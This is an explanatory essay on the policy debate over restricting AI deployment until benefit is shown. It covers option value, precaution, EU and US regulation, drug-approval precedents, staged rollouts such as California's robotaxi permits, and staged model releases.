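# Limiting AI Deployment to Demonstrated Benefit to Avoid Irreversible Harm

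## What limiting AI deployment means and why irreversibility matters

Limiting AI deployment to demonstrated benefit is a proposed rule that people should use an AI system only as widely as the evidence of its good effects justifies. The main argument for the rule is that some harms cannot be undone. Early and wide use risks little if an AI product's maker can fix the harm with an update, but a harm that nobody can fix is better discovered before the product is widely used. Opponents reply that holding back a useful system also does harm, and that much of the evidence comes only from use. The dispute involves the developers who build AI models, the deployers who use them, such as hospitals and banks, and the regulators who set conditions for both.

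### What a scope limit restricts

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. This includes releasing a model to the public, selling it to a few selected customers, or having the developer's own engineers write code with an unreleased model. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written jointly by companies, academics and civil society groups, sorts releases by how much control the provider keeps. In the most restricted releases, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. In less restricted ones, customers use it through a hosted service that the provider can monitor and cut off. In the least restricted, the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. The Partnership on AI notes that the developer can then no longer shut down what other people build with them.

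A scope limit is a rule that restricts the users, purposes, autonomy or scale of an AI deployment. A hypothetical AI agent (a system that can act as well as answer questions) might read patients' blood tests and medical records and adjust their doses of drugs such as blood thinners. Too little blood thinner lets clots form, and too much causes bleeding. A limit on users might let trained hospital staff use this agent but not patients at home. A limit on purposes might allow it to adjust blood thinners but not chemotherapy. A limit on autonomy might require a doctor to approve each dose, or let the agent change doses itself only within a narrow range. A limit on scale might restrict it to 500 patients in two hospitals rather than every ward in the country.

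These limits can be set separately, and it isn't obvious which matters most. An agent that acts alone on 50 patients can kill one of them before anyone checks its decisions. If an agent only proposes doses but is used nationwide, a doctor checks each one, but a small systematic error, such as slightly too high a dose for people with weak kidneys, would reach many patients. Doctors who have approved a thousand good proposals may also stop reading them closely.

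Some of that damage would be irreversible, meaning that it would be impossible to undo, or so expensive or slow to undo that nobody would. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time can't be reversed. In the two senses he finds more useful, people lose something distinctive that money can't replace, as when a species dies out, or they lose the freedom to choose differently once they know more. The dosing agent could cause either kind of loss. A patient could die, or a hospital could dismiss the pharmacists who used to set doses and find three years later that it can't get them back.

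### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists have an exact theory of the loss of freedom to choose, which they first worked out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in important cases, reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in its simplest form. In the first period, an owner must decide whether to develop a tract of land, which is permanent, or leave it alone for now. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth later, developed or wild, but everybody finds out at the start of the second period.

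Suppose, for illustration, that a cleared forest earns 60 in each of two periods. Left standing, the forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150, if it holds valuable plants, or 10, if it doesn't.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 80 | 100 |
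| Wait, then choose | 20 | 105 | 125 |

An analyst who compares only the two permanent choices will clear the forest, by 120 to 100. But the owner who waits gets to see which forest it is. If it is worth 150 it stays, and if it is worth 10 the owner clears it and earns 60, which averages 105. Waiting now wins. The gain from choosing after the news arrives, when the land is still untouched, is the option value:

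option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the values of preserved and developed land in the second period, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In the example, the option value is 105 − 80 = 25. It can never be negative, because choosing the better option after learning both values does at least as well, on average, as choosing before learning them.

The calculation does not assume risk aversion. The owner in the example cares only about average outcomes and should still hold back. Fisher makes this point to distinguish the idea from an older notion of option value that did depend on risk aversion. The point also matters for AI, because people often attribute the case for restraint to timidity.

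The theory also shows when restraint is a mistake. If the first period's farm income rises from 60 to 70, clearing is worth 130 and waiting 125, because the option is worth the same as before but delay gives up more income. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that the option is worth nothing if delay cannot bring new information. Few studies have measured how much it is worth in other cases. In a study of forests in Costa Rica that the OECD describes, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents wanted compensation for committing at once, without a year to learn more, equal to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

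Applying this idea to AI therefore requires some care. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, concludes from this literature that irreversible actions demand a "substantially elevated threshold". The model supports a higher threshold, but how much higher depends on what there is to learn and how soon, and the increase may be very small.

It also matters which act is irreversible. Trying the dosing agent on 50 patients under a doctor's supervision is easy to stop, though an injury to one of them may be permanent. Rebuilding every hospital's staffing around the agent is hard to stop, so option value is a strong reason against the rebuilding and only a weak one against the trial. If the agent is good, delay also causes permanent losses, because some patients will bleed or have strokes under the old way of dosing. The OECD finds the same problem in climate policy,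 where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the climate if nobody spends it. Sunstein argues that irreversibility in that case favours acting first and learning afterwards. Option value favours whichever course keeps more options open, whether that is acting or waiting.

The land model assumes that the owner learns by letting time pass, whatever happens on the land. This assumption fits AI badly, because a hospital may learn little about the dosing agent unless somebody doses patients with it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, therefore includes a limited trial as an option alongside full deployment and waiting.

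### Precaution and proportionality

Many governments adopted the precautionary principle to deal with possible permanent harms whose probabilities they could not estimate precisely. The principle has a weak and a strong form. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This does little more than rule out one reason for delay, since it does not require bans or cover measures that cost too much for what they achieve.

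The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to carry out an activity that might do serious harm, who must show that it is safe before it can go ahead. For the dosing agent, the weak form lets a health authority step in on early signs of overdosing, before a conclusive study, while the strong form keeps the agent switched off until its developer has proved that it poses no danger. Taken literally, the strong form is awkward because nobody has proved the existing way of dosing safe either.

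The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lies between the two and is much more specific than the Rio text. Before anyone invokes the principle, somebody must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as far as the data allow. A measure must then meet several conditions:

- It must be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
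- It must treat comparable cases alike and match what authorities have done in similar situations.
- Authorities must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. This goes wider than an economic calculation, and public health weighs more than money.
- Authorities must review it as the science develops. A measure stays in force while the data remain inadequate and the risk too high, however long that takes.

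The European Commission was cautious about the burden of proof. Some products need approval before sale, and their makers must do the scientific work first. *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary on EUR-Lex, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as examples. For other products, authorities may place the burden on the producer in particular cases but not as a general rule, and even then the producer only has to show that the product is not dangerous. Limiting AI to demonstrated benefit is a stricter standard, because it would also rule out an AI dosing agent that was harmless but no better than the doctor.

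Proportionality has a stricter meaning as a legal test that binds EU institutions whenever they regulate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out the test's three steps and applies them to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may create. For example, a regulator might tell a provider to run a six-month trial, with several hundred volunteers, to test whether its model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

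The order must first be suitable, which means that the regulator can learn something real about the risk from the trial and applies the demand consistently. Second, it must be necessary. If a two-week automated test would inform the regulator just as well, the long trial is unnecessary. Third, it must be balanced, so its burden may not clearly outweigh its benefit. Even if no less burdensome test would do, requiring six months of work on a model that has already failed every easier biology test would probably be too much.

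The word "clearly" gives the regulator some discretion, and courts allow more of it where the judgement is complex and rests on evidence. But Mougán and colleagues find that regulators have no settled method for deciding when a required evaluation is proportionate, so much of the decision depends on opinion. The second step constrains scope limits most, because anyone who wants to forbid the dosing agent outright has to explain why requiring a doctor's signature or capping patient numbers wouldn't protect people equally well.

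### Early ignorance and late rigidity

All of this assumes that an authority can act once it knows enough, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, doubted. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908, when its design was still easy to change, nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were plain, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing everything around it.

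Collingridge had little hope of better forecasts, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can repair it cheaply. Croy objects that this advice still depends on prediction, because ease of correction costs money and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. The objection seems right, and it applies directly to AI. A hospital that keeps its pharmacists on in case the dosing agent fails is paying for a safeguard without knowing how much it should spend on it.

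The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of experience with pollution, aviation and nuclear power and finds that regulators brought many risks under control. They succeeded where a new technology did harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust fumes, or where a few competent operators could build in many layers of safety. They had more trouble with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. By that standard, the dosing agent is one of the easier cases, because doctors know well what an overdose does. A general-purpose model that millions of people use for their own purposes is one of the hard ones. Even in the successes, regulation usually came late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article acknowledges that catching up late counts as success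 only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

### Four views

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do with a new AI system. Supporters of the benefit-first view think nobody should use it for a given purpose until its developer or deployer has shown that it does more good than a stated alternative. Supporters of staged access would start with limited use and expand it in steps, taking each step only if the evidence from the last one is good enough. Those who would limit only high-risk systems would restrict any system above a danger threshold fixed in advance and let developers deploy the rest freely. Advocates of wide deployment would release systems broadly, monitor them and correct faults as they appear.

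## The view that benefit must be shown first

Supporters of the benefit-first view would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy an AI system. This matters most when evidence is missing, as it usually is for a new system. If a regulator has to prove that the dosing agent harms patients, hospitals can use it before anyone has studied it. Under the benefit-first view, they must wait until the developer has shown that it helps patients.

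### The burden-of-proof argument

The developer of the dosing agent knows far more about it than anyone else. Its engineers have the test results, including the bad ones, and may be able to see every dose the agent proposes. Patients see none of this. As long as the burden of proof is on the regulator, the developer also has little reason to look for problems, because a bad result would hurt sales and the developer might avoid that loss by not testing.

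In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues find the same imbalance across consumer technology, where companies know more than their customers and profit from influencing them. They discuss requiring a licence that a company could get only by proving that its system will not harm people, but they do not firmly endorse the idea. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, whose work they cite, proposed in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) that some AI systems should be unlawful by default until their developers show that they are not discriminatory, manipulative or inaccurate.

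The usual alternative is to let companies sell first and pay for any damage later. That works badly when money can't repair the damage or when the victim can't show who caused it. The family of a patient who bled to death, for example, might not know whether to blame the agent, the doctor or the hospital. Prainsack and Forgó (2024) point out in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* that people harmed by digital technologies often have no legal remedy for this reason. A company that expects to pay for only some of the harm it causes will take too many risks.

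So far this is an argument for proving safety. The argument for also proving benefit is that people accept risks only in return for a benefit. Doctors give chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill, but nobody would accept the same side effects from a headache pill. If the dosing agent does no good, even a small chance of a fatal overdose is too much.

The argument has two weak points. It treats existing practice as the safe default, although patients also die under the old way of dosing. It also assumes that one party holds all the relevant information, but the developer knows the model and the hospital knows its patients, so a law has to specify what evidence each must produce.

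### Risk without benefit in the EU

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous they are presumed to be. Prainsack, a political scientist, and Forgó, a lawyer, object that the Act neglects the good a system does. They think this could hold back applications whose value to the public outweighs their risks. They also reject the idea that innovation is good in itself, and want regulators to ask who gains from a new product and who loses.

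The risk labels can also be arbitrary. The Act's high-risk rules cover software certified as a medical device, but a smartwatch sold as a lifestyle gadget is not covered even if it is just as risky. Prainsack and Forgó would instead judge uses of data by their public value, which they consider high when a use brings clear benefits and poses only minimal risks of substantial and undue harm to anyone. An online tool for these assessments has been available since October 2023.

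Unlike the benefit-first view, their proposal doesn't require proof of benefit before deployment. Weighing benefits would sometimes loosen the rules, because a large benefit could justify a risk that the Act now regulates heavily. They also leave open who would have to supply the evidence and what would happen if nobody could. Older rules in medicine settle both points.

### Precedents in medicine

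From 1938, American drug makers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, manufacturers have also had to supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a new drug does what its label claims, and they can't sell it until the FDA accepts that evidence and approves the drug.

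The thalidomide scandal was about safety, so it was not an argument for requiring proof that drugs work. The better argument came later, when the FDA applied that requirement to drugs approved under the old standard. It found roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Germany has a less strict rule for health apps. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe any app on an official list, and public health insurers pay for it. To get on the list, the manufacturer must show the federal medicines regulator that the app improves patients' health or the way they receive care. A manufacturer with only promising early data can apply for a provisional listing, normally for a year, and insurers pay for the app while the manufacturer completes a study. If the study fails to show the benefit, the regulator removes the app.

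The company loses revenue when its app is delisted, but it may still sell the app to people who pay for it themselves. Germany also withholds the provisional route from the riskier class of apps it admitted to the scheme in 2024. These apps must prove their benefit before they are listed.

### What US agencies had to show

In March 2024 the US government came close to adopting a general benefit test for its own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies operate, set out the test in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum numbered M-24-10. It covered systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. An agency that wanted to use such a system had to document the expected benefit, preferably in measurable terms such as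 shorter waiting times. If it couldn't measure the benefit, it was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

The agency then had to test the system in conditions close to real use. OMB told the agency not to use the system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks or if the tests did not confirm the benefits. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the file, and the agency had to repeat the tests at least once a year. An agency that had not adopted these practices by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver. The main weakness was that each agency's own officials judged its evidence.

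The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). For "high-impact" uses, agencies must still test the system before deployment, state its expected benefit compared with the existing process, and stop using it if they don't comply. However, OMB dropped the instruction not to use a system whose benefits don't outweigh its risks. An agency can now deploy a system whose documented risks exceed its benefits if an official signs to accept the risk.

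*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a move from precaution to a trade-off between benefit and risk. Langevin also considers the new waivers more permissive, but both memoranda allow waivers on the same grounds. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

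Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact uses, such as helping to review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn four others. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

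Officials have since narrowed the rules further. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports the office's reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and logic provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will still strongly influence who gets hired. By the office's reasoning, a veterans' hospital might argue that a doctor's review takes the dosing agent outside the rules.

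In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its prohibitions. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics complained that it needs no independent review and never expires. So US agencies still have to state a benefit for high-impact uses, but they have considerable freedom to decide which uses those are.

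### Necessity and proportionality

European police must answer to an outside judge when they use live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5 of the Act bans this use, with three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, national law must permit the use, and police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and keep it within strict limits on time, place and the people affected.

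The police must then get approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. Under the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that body may approve the use only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete everything they have collected.

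How strict this is depends on national law. Sweden's act, which takes effect on 1 July 2026, lets either a prosecutor or a court issue the permit, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. A prosecutor is unlikely to be neutral in judging whether the police need help finding a suspect. Critics writing for Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, consider the Act's exceptions vague and its safeguards insufficient.

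Necessity is also a different standard from benefit. The police have to show that a particular search requires facial recognition, and they could do so even if the system often misses the person they want. Under a benefit test, they would also have to show that the system finds more people than officers with photographs do.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, applies proportionality to AI of every kind. Under its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), anyone who chooses to use AI should justify the choice, and the method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a rigorous scientific basis. A human should make the final decision when it may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so failing to justify a system carries no penalty unless a government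 has written the principle into its own law.

### Building a benefit test

A regulator could combine the useful parts of these rules into a test with six elements. For the agent that doses warfarin, a common blood thinner whose dose needs regular adjustment, the test might read as follows.

| Element | Terms for the dosing agent |
|---|---|
| Named use | Proposing warfarin doses for adult outpatients, with a doctor approving each change |
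| Comparison | Dosing by the hospital's pharmacists |
| Outcome | Share of time that a patient's blood clotting stays in the safe range |
| Required margin | At least 3 percentage points better, with no sign of more serious bleeding |
| Scope granted | The named use, in similar hospitals, for up to 5,000 patients |
| Expiry date | Two years, or sooner if the developer changes the underlying model |

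The named use has to be narrow enough for one trial to represent it. "Helping with medication" would be too broad, since success with warfarin is weak evidence of success with chemotherapy.

The trial should compare the agent with what these patients would otherwise get, which here means pharmacists, although the developer might prefer to compare it with overworked junior doctors. If a printed dosing chart might do equally well, the trial should include it too, because an equal result would mean the benefit has nothing to do with AI.

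Choosing the outcome to measure is harder, because the bleeds and clots that patients care about are rare. If 5% of patients would have one during the trial and the agent would cut that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Time in the safe range varies more visibly from patient to patient, and a trial measuring it would need far fewer patients. But it is only a stand-in for bleeds and clots, which is one reason to cap the number of patients at first.

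The margin determines how much doubt the regulator will tolerate. One way to write the rule is:

measured improvement − 1.96 × standard error > required margin

The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the result, and 1.96 is the conventional multiplier for 95% confidence. If the trial has 250 patients in each group and their time in the safe range has a standard deviation of 20 points, the amount to subtract is about 3.5 points. The agent then passes only if its measured advantage over the pharmacists exceeds 6.5 points. An agent that is truly 8 points better would pass about 80% of the time, but one that is truly 5 points better would pass only about 20% of the time, even though it exceeds the required margin. Giving that agent an 80% chance of passing would take nearly 1,600 patients in each group.

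If benefit must be proven first, a regulator relying on a small trial will reject many good systems. Only a larger trial would let it approve more of them without also approving more bad ones. The regulator can reduce this problem by lowering the required margin where mistakes are easy to reverse. It could also accept a different kind of benefit. If the agent's main advantage is that it frees pharmacists for other work, the test could measure hours saved and require only that patients do no worse.

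The permission should cover only what the trial tested. If a doctor approved every dose in the trial, the result does not support letting the agent act alone. The expiry date keeps the burden of proof on the developer after approval, because the permission lapses without fresh evidence. During those two years, the hospital should keep enough pharmacists to take the work back.

An inconclusive trial counts as a failure under this test, and the pharmacists keep doing the work while the developer decides whether to pay for a larger one. The trial itself needs an easier standard, because nobody can show a benefit without treating patients. OMB's exemption for pilots in M-25-21 suggests reasonable conditions. The pilot must be small and short, a named official must approve it, and the people affected should be able to opt out where possible.

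### Models with no single use

The test works for the dosing agent because it is used for only one task. The language model inside it may also draft a nurse's emails, summarise scans and answer patients' questions at home. Prainsack and Forgó warn that it will be very difficult to define such a model's field of application in advance. Without a defined use, there is no comparison to make or outcome to measure.

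The best reply is to authorise uses instead of models. OMB already does this under M-25-21, so a hospital could use a model freely for emails but would have to meet every requirement before using the same model for diagnosis. European police who own a facial recognition system still need permission for each search. The 90 uses at Veterans Affairs suggest that even a very large institution can keep track of its uses. OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

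This reply answers much of the objection, but it depends on an institution that decides to use a model for a particular purpose and can apply for permission. No institution makes that decision when a person at home asks a chatbot how much warfarin to take. A regulator could order the provider to make the chatbot refuse dosing questions until it passes a test, but couldn't write a test for everything people ask.

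Models also get used beyond their authorised purposes. Homeland Security's new directive tells its staff to share AI models across the department. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that a model reviewed for one mission will end up in another, where the original privacy analysis may not apply. Some dangers also exist whatever uses are approved. If a model can help someone break into a power company's network, an attacker could use it for that without authorisation.

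### Drug-style approval for frontier models

These gaps are the main reason to consider approving the model itself. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of drug regulation would be rather badly suited to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

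Carpenter and Ezell's first objection is that the product is hard to define. Unlike a pill, a model changes after approval if somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. Regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do, but they may be unable to list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. Those harms can spread to people who never used the model, and responsibility may be split among the companies that build, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems, so their objections are strongest against adopting the whole approval system at once.

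*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and proposes a design in which a developer of one of the largest models would need approval before training it and again before deploying it. The report treats some preparations as urgent and lists others that governments should seriously pursue before applying approval regulation to frontier models.

Later proposals have kept prohibition as the default. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing programme. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks,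 to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

All these proposals concentrate on safety. None would require a developer to run efficacy trials, as US drug makers have had to since 1962, probably because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one trial to measure its benefits. Supporters of the benefit-first view could accept a safety approval for the model and a separate benefit test for each consequential use, such as drug dosing or hiring. Everyday conversation with a chatbot would then need only the safety approval.

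## The view that access should widen in stages

Supporters of staged access would let a few people at first use an AI system, under close monitoring, before anyone has proved that it does good. This addresses the most awkward problem for the benefit-first view, which is that nobody can measure a system's benefit without using it. It also keeps most mistakes small, because an AI agent that sets drug doses will have harmed far fewer people if it is found to be dangerous after 50 patients than after 50,000.

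### The parts of a staged rollout

A stage is a scope limit with a planned end. During the stage, somebody collects evidence, and at the end somebody decides whether to move to the next one. The rollout also needs to be reversible in case the evidence is bad. For the dosing agent, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Patients | Who decides the dose | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
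| 1 | 50 in one hospital | A doctor approves every dose | No dangerous proposal among the first 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 in five hospitals | A doctor approves every dose | Clotting control at least as good as the pharmacists' over six months |
| 3 | The same 1,000 | The agent, within a narrow range | No loss of control and no rise in serious bleeding over a year |
| 4 | 20,000 in fifty hospitals | The agent, within a narrow range | The same results, reviewed every year |

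Stage 2 adds patients and stage 3 adds autonomy. If the hospitals did both at once and bleeding rose, nobody would know which change to reverse.

The hospitals should write down the pass mark for each gate before the stage begins. By the end of the stage, the developer will have spent money and the hospitals will have rearranged their work, so both will be tempted to call a mediocre result good enough. The hospitals also need a rule for unclear results. The usual rule is to stay at the current stage and collect more evidence. This is more lenient than the benefit test, under which an inconclusive trial leaves the work with the pharmacists.

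Who decides when to widen access also matters. The developer earns more if access widens, while a regulator may see only the information the developer provides.

The rollout becomes harder to reverse as it proceeds, because by stage 4 some of the fifty hospitals may have laid off their pharmacists. Moving to a later stage should therefore require stronger evidence than moving to an earlier one.

### Genetically modified crops

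The European Union has taken a staged approach to regulating genetically modified organisms since 1990. Its current law, Directive 2001/18/EC, calls this the "step by step" principle. Under this principle, developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each new step only if an evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment supports it.

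In the EU, a new maize plant starts in a laboratory or a sealed greenhouse, moves to small field trials and reaches farmers last. Before a field trial, the developer sends the national authority a risk assessment and plans for monitoring and emergencies, and the authority has 90 days to respond. The developer must report the trial's results, and it can't sell the seed without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems that the plant could affect. Permission to sell applies across the EU, so other member states can object. It lasts at most ten years before renewal, and the developer must monitor the crop throughout. A member state can provisionally restrict the crop if new evidence of a risk appears.

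Containment comes first because release is hard to reverse. An authority that ends a field trial can't collect every seed and grain of pollen that has blown away, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall every copy.

A staged process can also stall. For years, EU farmers have grown only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU authorised in 1998. Some other crops passed the scientific assessment but got no further because national governments would not vote for them. Opponents of the crops may think this is right, since voters can reject a product for reasons other than risk. But a developer has little reason to pay for evidence if it expects to be refused whatever the results.

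### Driverless cars in California

California splits approval of self-driving cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got its permit for driverless testing in October 2020 and its deployment permit in September 2021. At first it could deploy driverless cars only in parts of San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides at night. On 10 August 2023 the commission extended this to all hours and the whole city, although local fire officials had complained that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. Eight days later, after a Cruise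 car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits but let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so Cruise returned to the first stage rather than leaving the programme. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

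Regulators were able to withdraw access, and one took a few hundred cars off the road within about three weeks. The checks before access widened worked less well. The two agencies took opposing steps in August, and in October the DMV depended on Cruise for its evidence. The DMV accused Cruise of not showing it the part of the video with the dragging, which Cruise denied. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not told officials what it showed.

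### What a harm-free stage can prove

The San Francisco accident took an unusual sequence of events, and small stages are bad at detecting rare harms. Suppose that the dosing agent sets 10,000 doses without seriously harming anyone. If each use independently has a chance p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

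(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 uses, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a wide release with 10 million uses would cause about 3,000 serious harms. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but a stage of 10,000 uses is too small to show whether it is.

| Uses without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harms this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
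| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night, more than twelve years.

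The formula also shows why it helps to widen access gradually. After n harmless uses, a next stage with k times as many uses could cause up to 3k harms on average, regardless of n. A thousandfold step from 10,000 uses to 10 million could cause the 3,000 harms, while a tenfold step could cause only about 30. If the true rate were as bad as 3 in 10,000, the first harm would probably come within a few thousand uses, so the hospitals could stop long before 30 harms.

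All this assumes that the uses are independent and that the next stage resembles the last. If the hospital gave those 10,000 doses to only 100 patients, and harm depends mostly on the patient, the evidence is closer to 100 observations than 10,000. If none of those patients had weak kidneys, the doses provide no evidence about people with weak kidneys.

The test misses harms that appear only after a stage has ended. If the agent's doses slowly weakened patients' bones and the fractures began after three years, a six-month stage would reveal no fractures, however many patients it included. A gate therefore needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of uses. Other harms appear only at scale. Two hospitals can't cause a national shortage of pharmacists, and criminals have little reason to look for a chatbot's weaknesses until many people rely on it. CFG, a European think tank, argues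 that dangerous capabilities may likewise become apparent only once a system operates in complex real-world conditions.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model in stages. That February it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse such as fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began releasing progressively larger versions in May and published the full model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. OpenAI therefore based the full release mostly on a lack of reported misuse.

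This was weak evidence, since the public didn't have the dangerous version. Other groups had built similar models by then. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staging had been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI also couldn't withdraw a version after releasing it, because it published the weights at every stage.

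*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises two later, more systematic accounts of these choices. Irene Solaiman's release gradient (2023) runs from fully closed to fully open models, much like the Partnership on AI's later scale, and includes gradual release as a separate step. Under Toby Shevlane's structured access (2022), developers provide a model's capabilities only through an interface they control, so they can later withdraw access, which OpenAI could not do in 2019.

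For several years, most developers released their models soon after testing them and adding safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic went back to withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

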